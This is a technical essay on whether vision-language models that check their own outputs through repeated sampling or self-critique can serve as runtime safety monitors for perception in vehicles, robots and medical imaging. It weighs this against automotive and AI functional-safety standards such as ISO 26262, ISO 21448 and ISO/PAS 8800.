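# Language-model self-verification as a runtime safety monitor for perception in vehicles, robots and medical imaging

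## Perception, runtime monitors and models that check themselves

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. Engineers now build VLMs into the systems that interpret sensor data for cars, robots and medical imaging, where the models sometimes report things that are absent or miss things that are present. In self-verification, a model checks its own output, either by answering the same question several times and comparing the answers or by judging an answer it has already given. This requires no extra sensor or known correct answer, so it can run while the system is working. Self-verification is therefore a candidate for a runtime monitor, a component that checks another during operation and triggers a safe reaction when it detects a fault or a dangerous output. It is harder to determine whether a safety assessor should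 accept self-verification in that role than whether it is useful.

### From sensor to decision

Perception turns raw sensor data into a description that later parts of a machine can act on. In an automated car, a trained model converts data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, typically with a class ("car", "pedestrian") and a position for each. A planner uses the list to choose a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys this process and describes how developers are adding vision-language models (VLMs) to it, mainly to interpret scenes that ordinary detectors misread. In radiology, the sensor is an X-ray machine or scanner, the output is a written report, and a doctor makes the decision. In both cases, perception errors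 can affect later steps. For example, a planner that relies on the object list will not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from it.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a VLM alongside a faster model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a sensor fusion encoder, which combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a "Driving VLM", which uses camera images to handle rare or complicated scenes. In the company's example, a vehicle ahead is on fire. The lanes may be clear, but the VLM can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a VLM alone is too slow and too poor at spatial reasoning to control a car from moment to moment, so it provides hints while the faster model handles the immediate driving.

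VLMs have a larger role in robots. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that plans a task, hands the movements to a separate lower-level model, and watches video to judge whether each step has succeeded. In tests, the VLM also triggered a safety reaction, halting a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resuming work only once the area was clear. But it often misjudged its own progress, placing video frames in the correct one of five bands of task completion 57.4% of the time.

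Older radiology software highlighted a suspicious spot for a radiologist to write up. Vision-language models can now process the whole image and draft many of the findings, as Palmer reported in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (2026). South Korea's regulator approved one such product, M4CXR, in June 2026. It generates preliminary chest X-ray reports, according to Kim's *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not cleared or approved a comparable product from the radiology company Harrison.ai, which is still investigational in the United States. According to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a radiologist reviews, edits and approves every draft.

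### The doer and the checker

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define a runtime monitor for perception as a safety component that sits close to the perception function, detects its hazardous errors and alerts the rest of the system. A good monitor makes hazardous situations rarer without reducing availability, the system's ability to do its job. Availability matters because a monitor that stopped the car at every frame would never miss an error, but the car would be unusable.

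The usual arrangement is the doer/checker pattern, in which one part acts and a second, simpler part can stop it. In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe a version for driving under the pattern's other common name, commander/monitor. The commander processes sensor data, works out where the road is free and plans a trajectory. The monitor computes its own map of free space using separate, simpler sensor processing. A final block sends the trajectory to the steering and brakes only if it lies entirely inside the monitor's free space. Otherwise, a backup system takes over. Mehmed and colleagues assume that the commander and the monitor fail independently, and that engineers can build the final block to ASIL D, the strictest grade in the automotive safety standard ISO 26262.

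The pattern is useful when checking is easier than doing. MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) bases a car architecture on the fact that finding a solution takes much more work than checking one. For example, testing whether a finished trajectory stays inside a given region is a geometry problem, and is easier than planning a route through traffic. Engineers can also verify a small checker thoroughly. But the doer must not be able to overrule the checker. Otherwise a fault in the doer can defeat both, and the doer has to meet the checker's standard.

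Waymo uses a related design. The driving model proposes trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks each one against physical constraints and traffic laws. It is not entirely clear how separate this layer is, because in Waymo's 2025 description the main foundation model also produces signals for trajectory validation.

Perception fits the pattern less well than planning does, because a checker confirming that a frame contains no pedestrian has to look for pedestrians, which was the original task. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out that vision has no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks, so researchers have turned to monitors that learn statistical signs of failure from data. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing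 aircraft. One checked that the aircraft was within its specified approach limits, another looked for images with unusual properties such as extreme brightness, and the third compared the model's internal signals with those recorded during correct detections. The model was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. With all three monitors running, undetected errors fell to 10.5% of the test images, but the monitors also rejected correct outputs on another 31.1%. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate a classification, so these figures don't show the best that monitors can do. They do give a sense of the performance a self-checking VLM has to compete with, which is some way short of perfect.

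### Two ways for a model to check itself

Suppose a car's front camera records two cars, a green traffic light, and a pedestrian in dark clothes who has just stepped into the lane from between parked vans. A VLM has instructions to list the road users and traffic lights in the frame. It returns "car, car, traffic light green". No hardware has failed and the answer is well formed, but the pedestrian is missing. (In a car like Waymo's, lidar and radar would give the system further chances to detect the person. The example matters most where the VLM's list feeds the decision with little else behind it.)

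Omissions of this sort are common. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) compared three VLMs' lists of the objects in 1,000 daytime street images from Boston with human labels. GPT-4o missed 2,123 objects and hallucinated 154, GPT-4.5-preview missed 1,591 and hallucinated 252, and the open model LLaVA missed 2,862 and hallucinated 1,418. All three models are old by late-2026 standards, so these totals are probably out of date. The more interesting result is that every model missed more objects than it hallucinated. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into physical actions, also lists failure to detect pedestrians among the dangers of building driving systems on VLMs.

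Self-consistency means sampling several answers to the same input and treating disagreement as a sign of error. VLMs usually choose their words with some randomness, so five runs on the same frame can give different lists of objects. If three of the five include a pedestrian, the monitor can detect the conflict and slow the car. If the pedestrian is so faint that no run includes them, the lists agree and the monitor misses the error. SelfCheckGPT, a technique that Mahawatta Dona and colleagues adapted for driving, splits the first answer into sentences and has a language model judge whether the other answers support each one. This is well suited to catching invented objects, but a check that looks only for support can miss omitted ones. It could pass "car, car, traffic light green" even when another run added "pedestrian", because the first answer contains no sentence about a pedestrian to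 test.

Self-critique means asking a model to judge whether its own answer is correct. The monitor sends the frame back with the list and a question such as "Is any road user missing?", and rejects the list if the model answers yes. This might work because looking specifically for missing people is a different task from writing the list. But the same network is processing the same pixels, so whatever hid a pedestrian the first time may do so again. Evidence on a related kind of self-report is discouraging. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), models were given a driving task with only some of the camera views, and they often claimed those views were enough to answer the question when the withheld views changed the answer.

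A VLM can also monitor a component other than itself. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a VLM receives a camera image with a separate planner's trajectory drawn on it and estimates whether a collision will follow. Because the raw estimate may be overconfident, the method aims to keep the probability of missing an unsafe trajectory below a user-set limit. The VLM did not produce the trajectory, so a good result would not show that it can find its own mistakes.

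### Counting what a check gets right

A check accepts or rejects an output, and the output is either correct or wrong. The pedestrian example gives the four outcomes:

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output correct** | Correct acceptance: a complete list passes | False alarm: a complete list makes the car brake |
| **Output wrong** | False acceptance: the list without the pedestrian passes | Correct rejection: the list without the pedestrian makes the car brake |

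Three measures follow, if wrong outputs are what the monitor is there to detect:

- Recall, the share of wrong outputs that the check rejects, is correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + false acceptances).
- Specificity, the share of correct outputs that it accepts, is correct acceptances ÷ (correct acceptances + false alarms).
- Precision, the share of its rejections that were deserved, is correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + false alarms).

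Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had LLaVA answer five times for each of the 1,000 images, and GPT-4o judged whether each of the other four answers supported the first. Because a second model did the comparing, this is not strictly a self-check. In the first run, the check rejected 305 of the 310 wrong answers (98.4% recall) but also 633 of the 690 correct ones (8.3% specificity), so its precision was only 32.5%. Rejecting the same number of answers (938) at random would have caught about 94% of the errors, so the check contributed little.

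In these numbers, 690 of LLaVA's answers count as correct, although only 7.8% of its lists matched the human labels exactly. The evaluation of the check apparently used a looser standard than an exact match, and under a stricter one some of the 57 acceptances counted as correct could be false.

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues report 8.26% as "recall" and 98.39% as "specificity", the reverse of the assignment above, because they count correct answers as the positive class. Their five "false positives" are therefore wrong answers that the check passed. Their printed definition of the term contains an error, but the percentages fit only this reading. Mehmed and colleagues use "false positive" for the opposite event, a safe trajectory that the monitor judges unsafe. Dario and colleagues use it in one paper both for a detector drawing a box where there is no runway and for a monitor rejecting a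 correct output. A reader who confuses these conventions would mistake a monitor that rarely passes errors for one that rarely raises false alarms. The terms "false acceptance" and "false alarm" avoid this ambiguity.

The counts also leave out how much harm each outcome does. Guerin and colleagues note that a car's failure to detect a pedestrian on the sidewalk is less hazardous than some other errors, so someone has to decide which errors count before computing recall. False alarms can also cause harm. Mehmed and colleagues describe a car whose monitor mistakenly makes it brake suddenly on a safe road, and the driver behind runs into it.

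### Accuracy, detection and reliance

People often conflate three questions about self-checking: whether it improves the model's average accuracy, whether it detects dangerous errors, and whether a safety case may rely on it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

In a hypothetical test, a VLM checks 1,000 frames that each contain a pedestrian and misses the pedestrian in 50. In 30 of those 50 frames, most repeat runs find the person. In the other 20, every run misses. A majority vote over several runs corrects the first 30 misses and raises accuracy from 95% to 98%.

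As a monitor on the original answers, the same sampling flags 30 of the 50 misses, a recall of 60%. The samples agree unanimously on the other 20, so those answers look as trustworthy as the ones for the easiest frames in the set. If the developers have already used the samples to vote, disagreement catches none of the remaining errors, so they can't claim both the accuracy gain and the 60% recall. The average can also hide differences between conditions. If the 20 unflagged misses are all night scenes, recall at night could be close to zero.

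A safety case that relied on the 60% would need evidence that it holds across the conditions in which the car will drive, that the verdict arrives in time, and that the car does something safe after a rejection. It would also have to address the use of one model as both doer and checker, since the doer/checker pattern requires a checker that is simpler than the doer and fails independently of it. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that language models may help a monitor anticipate events, but that enforcement must remain formal and the monitor should fall back on conventional logic when the model's suggestions are unreliable. It is a vision paper with no experiment to support this position, which may be too strict for systems whose hazards nobody can write down as formal rules. A check that catches 30 of 50 misses reduces risk if its false alarms are tolerable. Giving it safety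 credit, meaning a share of the risk reduction that the system is required to achieve, goes further, because engineers may then demand less of some other component, and the 20 pedestrians whom every run missed would depend on that weakened component.

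## What the automotive standards require of a monitor

Before anyone can give a monitor safety credit, engineers have to work out how much risk reduction the vehicle needs. In the car industry, they describe what could go wrong for the whole vehicle, rate each hazard and derive requirements for the parts. They then judge whether the monitor meets one of those requirements. Three documents cover most of this work. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 deals with faults in hardware and software, ISO 21448 deals with the limits of systems that rely on complex sensors, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI for use with the other two.

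### One hazard through ISO 26262

Engineers rate a hazard, such as an automated car in a city failing to brake for a pedestrian in its lane, rather than its individual causes. An incomplete object list from the VLM could cause this failure, but so could a broken camera or a software bug.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) sets out the rating's three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Hitting a pedestrian is rated S3 because it can kill. Exposure is E4 because a city car spends much of its time near people who could step into the road, and controllability is C3 because nobody is driving. The three numbers add up to 10, which means ASIL D. Totals of 9, 8 and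 7 give ASIL C, B and A. Lower totals are labelled "QM" in the table that *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) adapts from the standard, meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

Small changes in the situation change the rating. The road works rating below comes from *SaSeVAL* (2021), a paper on safety and security testing. It applies to a car that neither warns its driver of road works nor hands back control. The other ratings are illustrative.

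| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car, city streets | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
| Same streets, attentive driver who can often brake in time | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | C |
| Automated car approaching road workers | S3 | E3 | C3 | 9 | C |
| Driverless car on a road where pedestrians are rare | S3 | E2 | C3 | 8 | B |

Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, not how often the perception fails, so a better VLM does not lower the ASIL. Controllability is harder to rate without a driver. ISO (2018) defines it as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. Those people can include someone outside the vehicle, such as a pedestrian who jumps back, at least in principle. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls the rating "potentially problematic"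 for uncrewed vehicles. The cautious choice is to assume C3, the least controllable class.

Every hazard with an ASIL gets a safety goal, the top-level requirement from which engineers derive the others. Here it might be "The car shall not hit a pedestrian in its path because it failed to detect them (ASIL D)." A requirement on the monitor could be "If the object list omits a pedestrian in the car's path, the monitor shall detect the omission and trigger braking in time for the car to stop." This specifies an error, a reaction and a deadline but leaves the technology open, so the monitor could be a language model or a second radar. If only the monitor can prevent a collision after the omission, it inherits ASIL D. Engineers can lower the level by sharing the requirement among redundant parts, but only if those parts are sufficiently independent.

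The same analysis limits false alarms. Mehmed and colleagues describe a car that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. This is a separate hazard with its own rating, perhaps S2, E4 and C2, which gives ASIL B. A check like the one on LLaVA, which rejected about 92% of correct answers, would violate the safety goal for this hazard almost immediately if each rejection made the car brake.

For software, an ASIL determines which of the standard's development and testing requirements apply, rather than specifying a failure probability. These requirements fit a neural network badly. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) goes through them one by one. For example, testers must measure how much of the program's code their tests have executed. A neural network runs much the same code on every image, so a single frame can cover nearly all of it while revealing almost nothing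 about how well the network detects pedestrians. The standard also treats each failed test as serious at every ASIL, but a trained model normally gets some of its test set wrong.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that ISO 26262 implicitly assumes that engineers can specify everything the system should do. That assumption fails for perception because nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like in pixels. The training set stands in for the specification, so testers cannot fully verify the perception either.

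### The numerical targets and what they count

The numerical failure targets in ISO 26262 apply to random hardware failures. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the standard's definition of these as failures that occur unpredictably during the life of a hardware element and follow a probability distribution. A memory cell that flips from 0 to 1 is an example. Systematic failures follow deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can remove them. The standard considers only systematic failures for software, so the numerical targets do not apply to a monitor's software.

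Four measures matter here:

- Diagnostic coverage is the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control, in the definition that Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* reproduces. Engineers speak of low, medium and high coverage at 60%, 90% and 99%.
- The single-point fault metric is the share of possible hardware faults, weighted by how often they occur, that cannot defeat the safety goal on their own.
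- The latent fault metric covers faults that stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous. A monitor circuit that has silently stopped working is the usual worry.
- The hourly target, whose full name is the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures, limits how often such failures may defeat the safety goal.

The targets for cars are as follows. Several of those below ASIL D are recommendations.

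| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Hourly target |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 10⁻⁷ |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 10⁻⁷ |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10⁻⁸ |

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares the hourly figures with those of other industries. ASIL D corresponds to level 4 of the general industrial standard IEC 61508, which is that standard's strictest level. The strictest aviation level is ten times more demanding.

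Suppose the faults in a car's perception computer that could hide a pedestrian have a combined rate of 500 FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. With no safety mechanism, the design misses every target. A mechanism with 90% diagnostic coverage leaves 50 FIT. This is below the 100 FIT allowed for ASIL C, but the single-point fault metric is 1 − 50/500 = 90%, which is too low for ASIL C. With 99% coverage, 5 FIT remain and the metric is 99%, so the design meets both ASIL D targets.

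A VLM check's 99% recall can't be treated as "high" diagnostic coverage in the same calculation. Diagnostic coverage is a share of a failure rate, in failures per hour, which engineers estimate from data on the component, whereas recall is a share of the wrong outputs in a test set and depends on what the testers chose to include. If they add more pedestrians in dark clothes, recall may fall although the monitor is unchanged. The timing of failures also differs. A memory fault occurs at a moment unrelated to the scene, but a model that misses people in dark clothes between parked vans will tend to miss them whenever that scene recurs, in every car that runs the model.

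Researchers disagree about how far to take this objection. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that hardware techniques do not apply to machine learning, and that measuring software safety through random failures distracts from the design problems that cause systematic failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) defends probabilistic targets for learned components. It argues that safety standards already set a target for the overall safety function, and that systematic faults contribute to the overall failure rate even if nobody counts them. Engineers can therefore derive a target for the learned component from a fault tree, a diagram of how lower-level failures combine into a dangerous one.

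*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives such a tree for an emergency braking system whose model detects signs. The tree separates insufficient model performance from random hardware failure, and divides the former into confirming a sign that isn't there and failing to confirm a real one.

The second position seems better, provided that engineers estimate the model's share from its behavior in realistic driving conditions rather than copying it from the hardware table. This approach also gives a sense of how reliable the monitor must be. Suppose a VLM misses the pedestrian in 5% of encounters, and the car has one encounter an hour in which a miss would cause a collision. A check with 60% recall leaves 0.02 undetected misses per hour. Even a budget of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times looser than the ASIL D hardware target, would require 99.98% recall, or at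 most one undetected miss in 5,000. A real car has other sensors and sees each pedestrian in many frames, so the monitor would not have to achieve this alone, but the gap is so large that the exact figures in the example hardly matter.

The hardware targets still apply to the computer that runs the VLM and its check. Engineers often catch transient hardware faults by running a calculation twice and comparing the results. Self-consistency also compares repeated runs, but it is a poor substitute because its answers can differ by design, so a disagreement does not indicate a hardware fault.

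### When nothing has broken

ISO 26262 does not cover the pedestrian example well, because nothing has malfunctioned. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* states that the standard's scope excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the standard implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

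ISO 21448 fills the gap. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that functional insufficiencies cause. A functional insufficiency is a limit in what a system was specified or trained to do that causes danger although nothing has broken. The same missing pedestrian can fall under either standard:

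| Why the pedestrian is missing | Type of cause | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A memory error corrupts the camera image | Random hardware fault | ISO 26262 |
| A programming error drops the last item from the list | Systematic software fault | ISO 26262 |
| The model fails to recognize a person in dark clothes | Performance insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
| The developers never specified wheelchair users as road users | Insufficiency of specification | ISO 21448 |

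Most of a VLM's errors about a scene belong in the last two rows. SOTIF engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which an insufficiency becomes dangerous, such as dusk, rain or a gap between parked vans. They set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and collect evidence that the vehicle meets it, including evidence about situations nobody anticipated. ISO 21448 does not replace the ASIL with a scale of its own. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), it mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk.

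A self-checking monitor therefore has to satisfy both standards. SOTIF covers whether it notices pedestrians that the perception system missed, while ISO 26262 covers whether its processor, the code that compares the answers and the signal to the brakes work reliably. Even if a team built all those parts to ASIL D, the monitor could still fail to notice missed pedestrians at dusk.

### Requirements and arguments for AI

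ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It sets no minimum recall. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead guides developers in building a safety argument for their own project. It covers both AI that performs a vehicle function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a VLM monitor is in scope once engineers allocate a safety requirement to it. It does not cover hazard analysis, so developers take the safety goal and its ASIL D rating as inputs.

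The chapter on AI safety requirements is about making such inputs precise enough to test. Developers refine the range of inputs, restrict the errors that the output may contain, and choose metrics and thresholds. For the pedestrian monitor, the requirement might read: "For pedestrians within 40 meters who are at least half visible, by day and under street lighting, the monitor shall reject at least X% of lists that omit them and at most Y% of complete lists, with results for each lighting condition." X would come from the failure budget and Y from the safety goal on needless braking. A single average recall over mixed images would not satisfy this requirement.

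Some of the requirements don't fit VLMs well. This part of the chapter concerns supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples, and a long chapter on data covers the requirements, design and verification of datasets. A carmaker can do that work for its own test images, but probably not for the enormous general collection on which a supplier trained a VLM, so it would have to compensate with testing.

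The architectural measures in the contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft include redundancy, the handling of inputs unlike the training data, and confidence calibration with uncertainty quantification. Calibration means adjusting a model's stated confidence to match how often the model is right. Self-consistency is close to a form of uncertainty quantification, so a developer could present it under that heading. But the measures are examples, and a developer gets no fixed amount of safety credit for using one.

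The assurance argument has to combine the requirements, measures and test results. The specification covers the kinds of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and ways to evaluate the assurance argument. The draft's example also marks points where a developer should justify an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. For a self-checking monitor, one such point would be the assumption that the test images resemble the streets where the car will drive. The argument also has to remain valid after changes, since the specification includes periodic re-evaluation during operation, and renewed validation and approval after retraining. If a supplier replaces the VLM with a new version, the recall measured on the old one is no longer good evidence.

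UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centers on the safety case and lets developers choose the design. *Risk Management Core* notes that the standard explicitly covers risk assessment and requires developers to identify and document hazards. A log of those hazards helps them manage risk over the product's life. For the pedestrian monitor, the log would list missed pedestrians, needless braking and any hazard the check itself introduces, such as a delay.

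*Risk Management Core* also sets out its own requirements, including that developers should assess how much each safety measure reduces risk. ISO 26262 treats risk reduction as part of the ASIL process, so a team can follow the standard without recording how much the monitor reduces risk. The team needs that figure to claim safety credit for a self-check.

### Classifying the model and its job

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, also deals with AI in safety functions, but it applies to any industry, not only cars. It notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. Its example classification combines the AI's job with how well engineers can assure the technology. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes an identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety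 and AI Systems* (2024).

The job determines the usage level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, where it can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but without automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only in developing a safety-relevant system, where the resulting function can make automated decisions |
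| B2 | Used only in developing such a system, without automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation that it cannot affect it |

A VLM whose object list feeds the braking decision falls under A1. Its self-check could count as diagnostics and fall under A2, but if a rejection makes the car brake with no further decision, A1 seems more accurate. The report notes that a diagnostic's classification can depend on whether safety relies on it or whether it is one minor contributor among many.

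Level C, the most relevant to self-verification, includes AI that clearly further reduces risk but whose failure is not critical to keeping risk acceptable. One example is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A self-check would fit if it slowed the car in confusing scenes while a separate system remained fully responsible for emergency braking, and it could prevent accidents even though it would receive no safety credit.

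Teams have an incentive to choose a low level. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking gas will spread and shows the result to plant operators. The paper classifies the system as level D because a conventional emergency shutdown system works independently of it. That independence is a strength of the design, but operators who trust a wrong prediction might act differently and change the demands on the shutdown system, which sounds more like level C. A VLM that advises a robotaxi's remote operator would raise the same question.

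The second part of the classification is the technology class. Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. One product can contain several classes. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, a neural network's underlying C++ libraries are Class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely Class II or III.

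A lot depends on whether a VLM monitor falls in Class II or Class III. For Class III, the report offers no recognized route at any level from A1 to C, which rules out even a check without credit and leaves only level D. A developer who wants to use the monitor at levels A1 to C has to argue for Class II by naming the properties the monitor needs and the methods that demonstrate them. The classification also permits only offline learning at these levels, so a model that kept learning in service would not qualify.

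TR 5469 allows a monitor to use AI if the developer can justify the approach by the monitor's independence from the system it watches. Independence is the hardest condition for a model that checks itself to meet. TR 5469 also lists what to consider when developing a monitor, including the faults it should detect, how those faults appear at runtime, how different monitors compare, and what intervention should follow. On confidence scores, it states that classifiers often "fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs".

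### Drafts in progress

Much of this is under revision. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is developing the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series as a successor to TR 5469. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing general standards for functional safety do not comprehensively cover AI. Voting on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, closed on April 11, 2026. The hydrogen paper, from October 2026, still describes TS 22440 as a committee draft under development.

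The revision of ISO 26262 is further along. Drafts of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, the guidelines, are in a ballot that runs from October 14, 2026 to early January 2027. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the third edition would be published in 2027 and listed AI among the topics it needs to cover. Both drafts keep the sentence that excludes nominal performance from the standard's scope, so ISO 21448, whose revision began in October 2025, will probably still cover missed pedestrians.

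ISO also plans to revise PAS 8800. Its March 2026 proposal, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, would turn it into a series of standards, with general requirements first and later parts for particular methods such as machine learning. The rules on AI will probably change before a car whose development starts now goes on sale.

### What "certified" can mean

A supplier who calls a monitor "certified" may mean an assessor's certificate for a component, conformity with a standard, or legal approval of a vehicle.

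The supplier of a chip or software library often doesn't know which car will use it, so it assumes a set of safety requirements and develops the product to meet them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines "ASIL capability" as the capability to meet assumed safety requirements with a given ASIL. Even an accurate "ASIL D" certificate for a processor may provide no evidence that a VLM running on it will find a pedestrian. The carmaker also has to check that the supplier's assumptions hold in its vehicle.

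A claim of conformity can rest on an audit or an assessment. In ISO's vocabulary, an audit examines whether a process meets its objectives, and an assessment examines whether the product or part achieves the objectives of ISO 26262. A company can pass an audit of its development process before it has built the monitor. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so the assessor is always another organization. Its competence and independence matter, as does the document the certificate names. Certification to TR 5469 would mean little, because it is an informative report that sets no requirements.

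Legal approval applies to the vehicle. In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. Neither process gives every component its own approval as a safety device, so a supplier can't conclude that its monitor is approved because an approved car contains it.

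A useful certificate for a language-model monitor would list the exact model version, the safety requirement and its ASIL, the driving conditions, and the false-acceptance and false-alarm rates that the assessor accepted. A certificate that covered only the processor or the development process would not address whether the monitor catches a pedestrian that the perception system missed.

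## Checking by repeated sampling

A self-consistency monitor checks a language model's answer by running the model repeatedly and measuring how much the answers differ. They can differ because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. The temperature must be above zero for the check to work, because at zero every run gives more or less the same answer and agreement between runs is uninformative.

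Researchers first used repeated sampling to improve answers. According to the *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025), choosing the most consistent of several sampled answers makes models significantly better at arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. A monitor instead uses how well the sampled answers agree to decide whether to accept an answer.

### From samples to a score

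The check has five steps:

1. Give the model the same image and prompt several times and store the answers.
2. Split the answer under test into claims, usually one per sentence.
3. Test each claim against the other answers.
4. Combine the results into a score.
5. Accept or reject the answer by comparing the score with a threshold.

The simplest score is majority agreement, which suits questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a pedestrian is in the lane. If the most common answer occurs m times in n samples, then

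agreement = m / n

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, designed a score for free text. Each time a language model judges whether one of N further samples supports a sentence, "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score of sentence i is the average of these values:

S(i) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

A score of 0 means that every sample supports the sentence, and 1 means that none does.

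Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers scatter in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula for the version that needs only the text of the answers. If a share p_k of the K answers falls into cluster k, then

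H = −Σ p_k log p_k

H is 0 when all the answers agree and log K when no two do. None of these formulas contains the correct answer.

### One frame, three captions

Suppose a VLM describes the earlier frame, with the pedestrian in dark clothes, three times:

- Caption 1: "There are cars. There is a green traffic light. There is a cyclist."
- Caption 2: "There are cars. There is a green traffic light."
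- Caption 3: "There are cars. There is a green traffic light. There is a pedestrian."

The monitor scores each sentence of caption 1 with SelfCheckGPT. The sentences about the cars and the traffic light score 0 because both other captions support them. The sentence about the cyclist has no support in either caption and scores 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor deletes the sentence about the invented cyclist. If it averaged the scores over the whole caption instead, it would get 0.33 and accept the caption, including the cyclist. The monitor again misses the pedestrian omitted from caption 1, because the caption has no sentence about the pedestrian to test.

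The result is worse if the monitor tests caption 3. Captions 1 and 2 don't support its sentence about the pedestrian, so that sentence scores 1, the same as the cyclist, and the filter deletes the only correct mention of the pedestrian in the road.

The other two scores, majority agreement and semantic entropy, do better if the monitor tests a specific question, such as whether there is a pedestrian in the lane. The first two captions imply no and the third implies yes, so majority agreement is 2/3. The majority is wrong, but the car could still slow down because the captions disagree. Semantic entropy, with natural logarithms, is −(2/3 ln 2/3 + 1/3 ln 1/3) ≈ 0.64, out of a maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

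Repeated sampling can miss an omission if the questions come from the answer being checked. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues have a language model write questions based on the claims in the answer, so an answer that omits a pedestrian leads to no question about pedestrians. Engineers could avoid this with a fixed list of questions covering every kind of road user that matters.

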